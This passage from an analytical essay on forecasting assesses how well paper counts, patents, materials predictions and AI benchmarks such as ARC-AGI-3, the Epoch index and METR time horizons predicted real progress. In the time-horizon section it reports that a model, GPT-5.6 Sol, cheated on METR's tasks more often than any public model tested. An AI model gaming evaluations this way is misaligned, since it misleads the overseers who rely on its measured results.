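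In a more informative experiment, Sourati and Evans deliberately looked for compounds whose word vectors were close to a property but which were far from that property's specialists in the network. As they gave more weight to this distance, the share of compounds that scientists went on to study fell quickly. The compounds' average calculated merit stayed high for longer, and for some properties it rose above that of the materials scientists studied. So how likely a compound is to be studied is at least partly separate from how promising it is. The evidence on merit is weaker than the evidence on attention, though, because for thermoelectrics it rests on the same kind of calculated power factor, and nobody made the neglected compounds to test them.

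### Graphene from papers to products

Even a material with excellent measured properties may have few uses. Physicists first isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Specialists in carbon nanotubes, which are essentially rolled-up graphene, moved into the field, and papers and patents surged. As with fuel cells, the boom in research did not indicate which products would follow.

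In 2012 Konstantin Novoselov, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on graphene, and his colleagues published a roadmap with dates for graphene's uses. According to Lancaster University's *How the wonder material graphene could change our lives* (2012), they expected the first graphene touchscreens on the market within three to five years and a prototype of rollable electronic paper by 2015. They expected photodetectors and high-speed wireless devices to take until at least 2020, and thought graphene would probably not replace silicon until around 2030.

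The early forecasts came true only in a narrow sense. Engineers demonstrated a flexible display containing graphene in 2014, and a small run of Chinese phones had graphene touchscreens in 2015. But most touchscreens still use indium tin oxide, the material graphene was supposed to improve on, and chipmakers still use silicon.

Novoselov predicted the order of applications more successfully. He expected those that need only low-grade graphene to come first. *Graphene Roadmap Briefs (No. 3)* (2024) identifies composites, batteries and electronics as the areas most likely to lead to mass production. Composites and batteries can use flakes instead of the near-perfect sheets that fast transistors need.

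Market forecasts are harder to score because analysts don't agree on the size of the market today. The same study combined figures from 103 commercial reports published between 2013 and 2022. The resulting forecast was $1.5 billion in 2027, according to the Graphene Flagship, a European research programme. At the 20 to 30% annual growth reported by idw, a German science news service, the market would be about $1.2 billion in 2026. Stratistics MRC's *Graphene & 2D Materials Market Forecasts to 2034* puts the 2026 figure at $16.2 billion.

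The larger figure includes other materials a few atoms thick, but these would have to outsell graphene many times over to explain a thirteenfold gap. The company's stated growth rate of 30.7% a year also doesn't match its own totals, since going from $16.2 billion in 2026 to its forecast of $180 billion in 2034 requires 35% a year.

### Predicted, made and useful

Researchers now also use computer models to propose compounds that nobody has made. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), Merchant and Cubuk announced that GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. Here "stable" means that no mixture of other known or predicted compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy than the crystal.

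Such calculations usually assume that the temperature is absolute zero and that each element has a fixed place in the crystal. Chemists make most inorganic compounds at high temperatures, where similar elements tend to swap places. The resulting compound may be disordered, with different properties, and may already be known.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, proposed that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. They picked ten of GNoME's stable compounds at random and found that each corresponded to a known structure. About 11% of the full list contained radioactive elements such as promethium or plutonium, which makes most of those compounds impractical. They argued that the rest should not be called materials either until somebody shows that they are useful.

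DeepMind told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of GNoME's compounds. That is about 0.2% of the compounds GNoME predicted to be stable, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, measured a success rate by trying to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered structure at the intended composition, though two had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight turned out to be known already, and only three were entirely new compounds in a predicted structure. For three of the failures, the X-ray data could not rule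 out the predicted structure.

The table compares this with four other tests that they review.

| Predictions tested | Attempted | Formed | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gianluca and colleagues' database compounds | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Compounds from one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Database compounds filtered for ease of synthesis | 16 | 7 | 1 |
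| Targets of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory | 57 | 36 | Disputed |

The chemical family did so well partly because its compounds follow a simple rule about their number of electrons. According to the calculations, the six purest products were also far more stable than most of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made. The filtered compounds come from *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), which used machine learning to select candidates that a laboratory could probably make. Six of the seven compounds the team made had been reported before, so the filter may have worked partly by picking out compounds that chemists already knew how to make.

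The dispute over A-Lab concerns both its data and what counts as a new compound. Its team reported 41 new compounds, but critics concluded that none was new and that about two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the targets. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a later correction upheld 36 successes, marked four as inconclusive and narrowed "new" to mean new to the laboratory's own system. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told Nature that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound without a recipe, but not for counting discoveries.

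A similar problem affected MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates new crystal structures. Its developers made one of its proposed compounds in the laboratory to show that the system worked. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) reports that this was a disordered compound already in MatterGen's training data. Chemists had made it by 1971.

Better selection of targets could raise the success rate. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that eleven of their targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the stability threshold in one database and passed a computational test of whether the crystal would hold together. Eight of the eleven (73%) formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team identified this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds. The experiment also used only one synthesis method, and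 some of the targets that failed to form might do so under other conditions.

These counts don't measure usefulness. Three of the 34 targets came from a search for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Only one of the three formed, and it was already known. Even a new superconductor would have little commercial value unless it worked at a practical temperature and could be made into wire affordably.

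Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* applies a similar distinction to language models. The start-up asked seven models, which now have newer versions, to find materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. The best model found an average of four materials per run that passed the computational checks. Across all seven models, only one of the materials had a plausible synthesis route.

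## Papers and patents as signals of AI capability

Forecasters have also applied these methods to AI papers and patents. Klavans and colleagues had reason to expect good results there, because their 2014 forecasts had been especially accurate in computer vision and language.

### The ten topics of 2018

In 2020 Klavans and colleagues published a list of the ten clusters in this discipline with the highest scores in 2018. They expected each cluster's share of all papers to grow by more than 8% a year until 2021. The last column of the table gives the number of papers each cluster would have needed to grow that fast, assuming it was at its peak in 2018 and the whole literature grew by 2% a year.

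| Topic | Papers in 2018 | Papers needed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 964 | 1,290 |
| Fault diagnosis in machinery | 142 | 190 |
| Convolutional neural networks, widely used to analyse images | 4,238 | 5,670 |
| Semantic segmentation (labelling each part of an image) | 1,038 | 1,390 |
| Deep computational models | 58 | 78 |
| Image captioning | 615 | 820 |
| Hate speech detection | 105 | 140 |
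| ReLU networks, built from a simple mathematical function | 62 | 83 |
| Few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) | 53 | 71 |
| Word embedding (as in Word2vec) | 1,831 | 2,450 |

Nobody appears to have published a score for this list. The team planned to score it once it had data for 2021, but the data that Boyack and Klavans released in 2022 cover forecasts made from 2016. Six to eight of the top ten computing clusters surged after 2014, depending on the map. If the method did as well on this list, six to eight of its ten topics surged.

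Some indirect evidence suggests that parts of the list were right. In October 2020, Rahkovsky and colleagues used almost the same score on a different map, and their top-ranked AI clusters again included generative adversarial networks and hate speech detection. The score favours clusters whose share of papers has peaked recently, so these two topics had probably not faded by then. This doesn't show that they grew by 8% a year.

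### Where language models stood

The 2018 list did not include the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and in October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that set records on many language tests. The nearest topic on the list was word embedding, and transformers soon replaced its older forms for most purposes.

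Even a correct forecast could have misled an investor. New papers join existing clusters, so early papers on transformers may have gone into the word-embedding cluster. If they made that cluster surge, the forecast would count as correct, but an investor who trusted the cluster's label would have backed word embeddings just before they were replaced.

In October 2020, Rahkovsky and colleagues flagged 161 of 600 AI clusters as likely to surge by May 2023. OpenAI had already announced GPT-3, a transformer that could write long passages of fluent text, and it released ChatGPT before the forecast period ended. The forecast's top five language clusters were natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another), text completion, conversation models, word embeddings across languages, and hate speech detection. Text completion and conversation did become important, but the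 list gave no indication that a single system would soon do both and write software as well.

About half of the flagged AI clusters were in computer vision and only 12% were in language. Funding may partly explain this. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funded more AI research than any of the other five funders in the study, and it favoured computer vision. As with fuel cells, paper counts partly reflect what governments choose to fund.

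A long list of forecasts is also a weak warning, because readers have to work out which few matter. CSET counted 597 AI clusters with a forecast of extreme growth when it used a looser definition that included any cluster with more than 10% AI papers.

Growth in the number of papers on a topic was a poor guide to what systems would be able to do, even when the topic proved important. Few-shot learning was the smallest of the ten topics in 2018, with 53 papers. Many researchers working on it were designing special training methods for systems with few examples to learn from. GPT-3 then learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, mainly because OpenAI had trained a very large model on a great deal of text. Someone could have predicted the number of few-shot papers perfectly without foreseeing this. Generative adversarial networks were the top topic of 2018, but developers of image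 generators later turned mostly to diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise.

Paper counts have also led to doubts about deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as a whole. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) covered 25 years of research and suggested that the era of deep learning might come to an end. This has not happened in the nearly eight years since.

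### A patent ranking with deep learning below average

In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) estimated how quickly each branch of AI was improving. They found no performance measure that covered all of AI, so they used patent centrality, which Triulzi and Magee had calibrated on 30 other technologies. They identified 19,978 AI patents granted in the United States up to September 2020 and sorted them into methods and applications.

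| Branch of AI | Type | Estimated *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine learning | Method | 0.92 |
| Multi-task learning | Method | 0.86 |
| Logic programming | Method | 0.73 |
| Meta-learning | Method | 0.69 |
| Neural networks and deep learning | Method | Below average |
| Generating text | Application | 1.96 |
| Dialogue | Application | 1.20 |
| Knowledge representation | Application | 0.76 |
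| Robotics | Application | 0.59 |
| Computer vision | Application | 0.47 |

Rule-based machine learning finds many local rules in data instead of fitting one model to all of it. Multi-task learning trains a system on several problems at once, and meta-learning uses experience with some problems to learn others faster. Knowledge representation means encoding facts about the world in a form a computer can use. Rezazadegan and colleagues stressed that all four are important for the future of AI. They called the low rate for deep learning perhaps their most striking result and warned that deep learning's progress could stall for lack of computing power.

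AI progress up to 2026 came mainly from deep learning. The leading systems that write text, generate images and operate computers are all large neural networks, and rule-based machine learning contributed little to them.

The ranking of applications did much better. It put text generation first, using only patents dated at least two years before ChatGPT. The paper appeared after ChatGPT, but its formula came from earlier work, which left less room to tailor the result.

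Text generation came first and deep learning below average, even though the best text generators use deep learning. This is probably because the method averages over all the patents in a branch. Suppose deep learning has 1,000 patents, of which 200 are highly central, and rule-based learning has 50, of which 20 are. Rule-based learning has the higher average, although deep learning has ten times as many highly central patents. The most capable AI system depends on the best ideas available, and routine patents on neural networks lower the average without making those ideas worse.

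The differences between branches of AI are also small compared with the likely error. The estimate for rule-based learning is 1.3 times the one for meta-learning, while the forecasting method's typical error is a factor of 1.8. The *k* of 1.96 for text generation is far above any rate measured for the original 30 technologies. It would mean that performance multiplies by seven every year, but Rezazadegan and colleagues did not specify which measure of performance would grow. They acknowledged that the lack of an agreed measure made their results hard to validate, and they relied partly on general reasons why each branch should improve quickly or slowly.

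They wrote that their results concern industrial and patented AI and may not reflect academic research or open-source software. A factory may well prefer a rule-based system whose decisions its engineers can inspect, even if a neural network scores higher on tests. This is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a forecast of the most advanced AI. But they also offered the ranking much more broadly, as a guide to which branches deserved investment "for future advancement of AI". Industry has also adopted deep learning widely, for language as well as images.

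The defence is stronger for some of the other methods they favoured. A large language model learns many tasks at once and can pick up new ones from examples, which is what researchers in multi-task learning and meta-learning wanted. Patents on neural networks also overlapped considerably with those on multi-task learning, so the two were not entirely separate. Neural network patents overlapped little with those on rule-based learning, the top-ranked method. This makes rule-based learning the clearest test of the ranking, and it did not live up to its rank.

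### Late and missing records

Part of the problem was that the data was old. The patents ran only to September 2020, three and a half years before the paper appeared, and many of the inventions were at least two years older than that. Few of the inventions can have involved large language models.

Patent applications still normally stay secret for 18 months, so one first filed in June 2025 would be published in December 2026. Some advances are never patented. Rezazadegan and colleagues point out that nobody patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and that companies such as Meta release important software openly. Patent offices also restrict claims on abstract ideas, which many algorithms resemble.

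Better statistical methods can't make up for this. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (Yousef, Ye and Cheng, 2026) studied 201,710 new combinations of patent classes that first appeared between 2002 and 2022. It used seven facts available in a combination's first year to predict how inventors would reuse it over time. The predictions had an accuracy score of 0.914, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. But the calendar year alone gave 0.874, which is 90% of the improvement over guessing. The year can't help a forecaster choose among technologies that emerged this year, because it is the same for all of them.

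Papers appear sooner than patents, but databases need time to collect them. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from 2026, describes new figures that cover research only up to 2024. ETO's cluster forecasts are more current, using papers through 2025. The clusters that ETO now expects to surge include one on vision-language models that control robots and one on AI agents in space exploration. Both were already among the fastest-growing 1% of clusters, so these forecasts predict further growth in booms that were already visible.

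Journals add a further delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a paper describing it in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI systems, also appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and reached *Nature* in 2026. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this delay when collecting recent advances from eight disciplines. It used *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* for the natural sciences, but for AI it used weekly lists of popular papers, the most upvoted and cited papers on the Hugging Face website, and records of test scores.

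Preprints can't help if a laboratory doesn't publish its methods. The references in the same paper give a small indication of how common this is. Wu and colleagues cite technical papers for DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they cite the companies' announcements, which report what a model can do without fully explaining how the company trained it. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* describes the field's culture as remarkably open but adds that this may be starting to change in some ways. How much companies withhold is hard to measure because unpublished work leaves no papers to count.

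Companies can also improve AI without many new ideas to publish. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was about a hundred times as large. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, the best result was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May. Whether that gain came from scale or new methods, one product release adds almost nothing to a yearly count of papers.

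### Who works on what, and how methods spread

Papers and patents are much better evidence of what people are working on than of AI capability. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that authors in China contributed to 34% of the papers in the 600 AI clusters, compared with about 18% each for the European Union and the United States. The shares varied greatly by topic. Authors in China contributed to 58% of the papers on one method of detecting objects in images but only 1% of those on bias and fairness in AI, where the US share was 48%. The true shares may be somewhat different, because nearly 40% of papers in the underlying data had no recorded country.

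The 2018 list is also useful for seeing which organisations were building expertise in neural networks, whether or not its topics surged. On four of the ten topics, a company published more papers than any university. Google's parent company, Alphabet, led on generative adversarial networks, few-shot learning and ReLU networks, and Microsoft led on image captioning.

The records also show how methods move between fields. Rezazadegan and colleagues concluded from citations between patents that robotics drew heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. ETO looked for fast-growing clusters of at least 2,000 papers in five years. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 qualified, and 21 of those were about AI. Large language models led the group, which also included clusters on diagnosing plant diseases and monitoring lithium-ion batteries. So language models stood out in the literature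 only after they had become important.

Even these counts depend on what the analyst includes. ETO's *New features* notes that there is no universally accepted way to identify an AI paper, and describes the addition of large language models as a separate topic. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword searches can become outdated. A search designed in 2017 would probably not have included "large language model", so it could have missed some of the boom in research on these models.

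PreScience, a newer benchmark from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, uses roughly 100,000 papers on AI and related subjects. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, it tests whether AI systems can predict who will write a paper together, which earlier work they will use and what they will contribute. These targets are close to what papers record, but a correct prediction would not show what a system resulting from that research can do.

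### Forecasts by language models

Language models are trained on much of the scientific literature, so they are another way to make forecasts from it. Wu and colleagues built the CUSP benchmark to test them, with 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Models have to choose which of four approaches will solve a problem, predict whether a stated result will appear by a given date, and predict when an advance will become public. Some questions also require the model to propose its own solution. The table gives results for advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

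| Model | Chose the right approach (chance 25%) | Predicted whether (chance 50%) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 53% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 45% | 4 months late |

The models were good at recognising a promising approach but not at predicting whether a result would appear. They were also much worse at suggesting approaches than at recognising them. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the approach that worked, though another language model did the grading.

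The results on whether an advance would happen are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers created questions with the answer "no" by altering true findings. For example, one study found that certain compounds made opioid painkillers more effective in mice, and in the altered version they did not. Such questions test whether a model can guess the details of an experiment, which is different from predicting whether a line of research will succeed. GPT-5.4 also got only 50% right for results published before its training data ended, even though it might have seen the answers, so the questions were hard at least partly for some reason other than that the answers lay in the future.

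GPT-5.4's forecast dates were late partly because of how the researchers chose the events. All of the events had happened by March 2026, and the model's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecasts could be at most about seven months too early but years too late. Advances that it forecast for the near future but that still haven't happened are missing from the test, as they were from the timing errors in the audits of older forecasts.

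Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that always gives the average date of the events. On a scale where an exact month scores 1 and an error of *d* months scores exp(−0.1*d*), the rule scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's questions and GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. However, the comparison favours the rule, which uses an average date that nobody could have known at the time.

Given the same evidence about 100 AI advances, people correctly judged whether a result would appear 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But they took the test after many of the events had happened, and may have remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. Newer models have since superseded all six models in the main test, so these scores don't establish how well current systems can forecast.

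The models predicted dates better for AI than for most other fields, with an average score of 0.48 compared with 0.20 to 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. They were worse at choosing the right approach in AI (53%) than in biology (64%). This fits the history of language models, where it was hard to tell from the literature in advance which approach would work. But the models could still underestimate AI's pace. When Wu and colleagues gave them the April 2026 score on OSWorld-Verified and asked when the best system would reach 83%, every model predicted a date after May.

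## Benchmark scores and the dates of AI milestones

Forecasters who want to estimate when AI will reach a capability milestone often start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They do this because a benchmark score, such as 83% on OSWorld-Verified, measures something an AI system has done, unlike a count of papers, and because laboratories often publish scores on the day they release a model.

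To forecast the date of an AI milestone from benchmark scores, a forecaster chooses a benchmark, fits a trend to past scores, decides which score will represent the milestone, and argues that a system with that score would have the ability the milestone describes.

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the best model would score 85% that summer on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score in August was about 75%, as tdko noted on the forum LessWrong. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% the following spring, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Models therefore passed 85% less than a year later than the scenario predicted.

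A threshold near 100% is risky because tests often contain mistakes. Import AI reports that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous, so even a model that recognized every image correctly might never score 97%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had just graded four benchmarks and found three of them flawed, and that it had too little information to grade another four.

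### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with figures from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

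| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

No curve fitted in March could have predicted when this would happen. All the scores were close to zero, so there was no slope to extend, and an S-curve fitted to them could have started rising at any time after the last observation, as happened with the young arXiv categories.

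Even in June, a forecaster could have justified almost any date from two scores a month apart. A straight line through the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reaches 50% in 2030, while an S-curve through the same scores reaches it in September 2026. If the forecaster replaces GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, because it came from the same company as Opus 4.8, the S-curve reaches 50% at the end of July. The September date turned out to be right, but nobody had grounds for preferring it in June, since the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by a quarter of a percentage point.

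Scores on the previous version of the test did not help predict the ARC-AGI-3 results either. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% to 90.4%), but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

The result also depends on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, where it reached 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapted setup, and it scored 70.3% on the standard one. A forecast made in March that a model would pass 95% by December would therefore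 have come true on the adapted setup but not yet on the standard one.

Forecasters have to specify which setup they mean, because both are defensible. The standard one tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to how people use the product.

The test's designers were surprised too, because they had expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to win. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

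### A scale built from many tests

A benchmark carries little information while every model scores near 0%, and little again once the best models score near 100%. On ARC-AGI-3 only three months separated the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and the model's expected score is

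score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model whose capability is ten points above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model ten points below it should score 12%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, so it can compare two models even if they have few tests in common.

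Epoch AI scores models on a scale with arbitrary units, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by the autumn of 2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. Extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026, so the record came about five months earlier than the trend predicted. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it was, because Epoch AI calculated the slope using data from well after GPT-5's release, which a forecaster in August 2025 would not have had.

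The slope of 14 points a year may no longer be right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a version of the index called AECI to estimate that progress in Anthropic's models had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. On LessWrong, dprkay redrew the chart and found that the points also fit a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

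The choice changes the forecast date. From 174 in November 2026, the index would reach 200 in about September 2028 at 14 points a year, but in autumn 2027 if the whole frontier had sped up by a factor of 1.9. A forecast that the index will reach 200 must still be translated into a forecast of something people want to know. Epoch AI also re-estimates every score when new results arrive and may revise the calibration points, so the forecaster should say which version of the index counts.

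Forecasters can convert the index into an expected score on a particular benchmark only if models have already scored well enough on it to reveal its difficulty and slope. Suppose the best model scores 0.5% on a new test. If the slope is 0.2, the model needs another 26 points on the index to score 50%, which takes almost two years at the usual pace. If the slope is 0.8, it needs fewer than seven points, which takes about six months. The 0.5% score is consistent with either slope, just as early paper counts are consistent with either a low or a high ceiling. A composite scale could not have predicted in March when models would reach a given score on ARC-AGI-3 either.

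### The length of tasks

METR's own measure has units that people can understand. Its staff pay skilled programmers and engineers to do a set of tasks and record how long each takes. They then have an AI model try the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. A "two-hour task" takes two hours for a capable newcomer, not for someone who already knows the project.

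When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR warned that the pace might have picked up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later revision, puts that faster pace at a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The table counts a working week as 40 hours and shows what each trend would have predicted from March 2025.

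| | Horizon in September 2026 | Date of a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 5 hours | June 2028 |
| Doubling every four months | 19 hours | January 2027 |
| Reported | About 40 hours | About September 2026 |

The trend based on six years of data predicted a date nearly two years too late, while the one based on a handful of recent models was about four months too late. METR also changed its tasks along the way, adding much longer ones, so some of the difference may come from the change in measurement.

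Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives an idea of how surprising the miss was. A doubling every seven months is an improvement rate of 1.19 a year. At that rate, the link they found between speed and noise gives a yearly noise of 0.92. For a forecast 18 months ahead from six years of data, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is

0.92 × √(1.5 + 1.5²/6) = 1.26

or a factor of 3.5 either way. The central forecast of 5 hours then has a 95% range from 25 minutes to 59 hours. The outcome of 40 hours lies inside it, towards the top. The bottom of the range is impossible, since the best horizon on record can't fall below the 50 minutes that models had already reached. And the noise figure comes from technologies that improve far more slowly than AI, so it is only a rough guide.

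The same calculation gives a wide range when applied to future horizons. Faisal reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by September 2027. With three years of data on the faster trend, one standard deviation is nearly a factor of eight, so the range runs from a little over one working week to a year and a half.

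Rapid progress keeps errors in dates small, as it does with the falling cost of computing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress.

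Fithian (2026) points out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024, when the best models were crossing that range, but not why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

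The measure is also running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR couldn't settle on a number for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 16 months of progress at the current pace.

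Other extrapolations of task length have become outdated even faster. One team used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models would reach a 30-minute horizon by the end of the decade on tasks done without first writing out their reasoning. The team's follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so models may have reached the forecast horizon in September 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, predicted that overall growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

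### Forecasters and surveys

Human forecasters can use more than a trend line, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The best model in 2021 had scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. They were too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They predicted 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%.

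The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better on this question, though neither group did well, and one event is weak evidence of whether 8.6% was a reasonable estimate.

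In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked hundreds of AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. The median answers were late 2024 for writing simple, readable Python programs and 2026 for writing a good high-school essay. Language models could do both by 2023. The median answer for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was early 2022, but no robot could do this by then.

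Forecasters' dates were too late for text and mathematics and too early for robots and robustness. Someone who concluded from MATH that AI always arrives sooner than experts think, and so moved every forecast earlier, would have made the laundry forecast worse.

Fye and colleagues concluded that, for older technologies, experts judge "whether" better than "when". The AI surveys are consistent with this, since models did go on to write the programs and the essays, years away from the expected dates, but I doubt that the surveys test "whether" at all. They asked for dates, and researchers mostly ask about milestones they think AI will reach eventually, so a forecaster who said yes to everything would have a good record so far. A real test would need a list that includes some milestones AI never reaches, and it would take a long time to score.

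### From a score to an ability

A forecaster might get the first three steps right and correctly date a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and had a time horizon of at least 11 hours on METR's strictest count. Someone might reasonably have supposed that a model with these results could do a machine-learning researcher's job.

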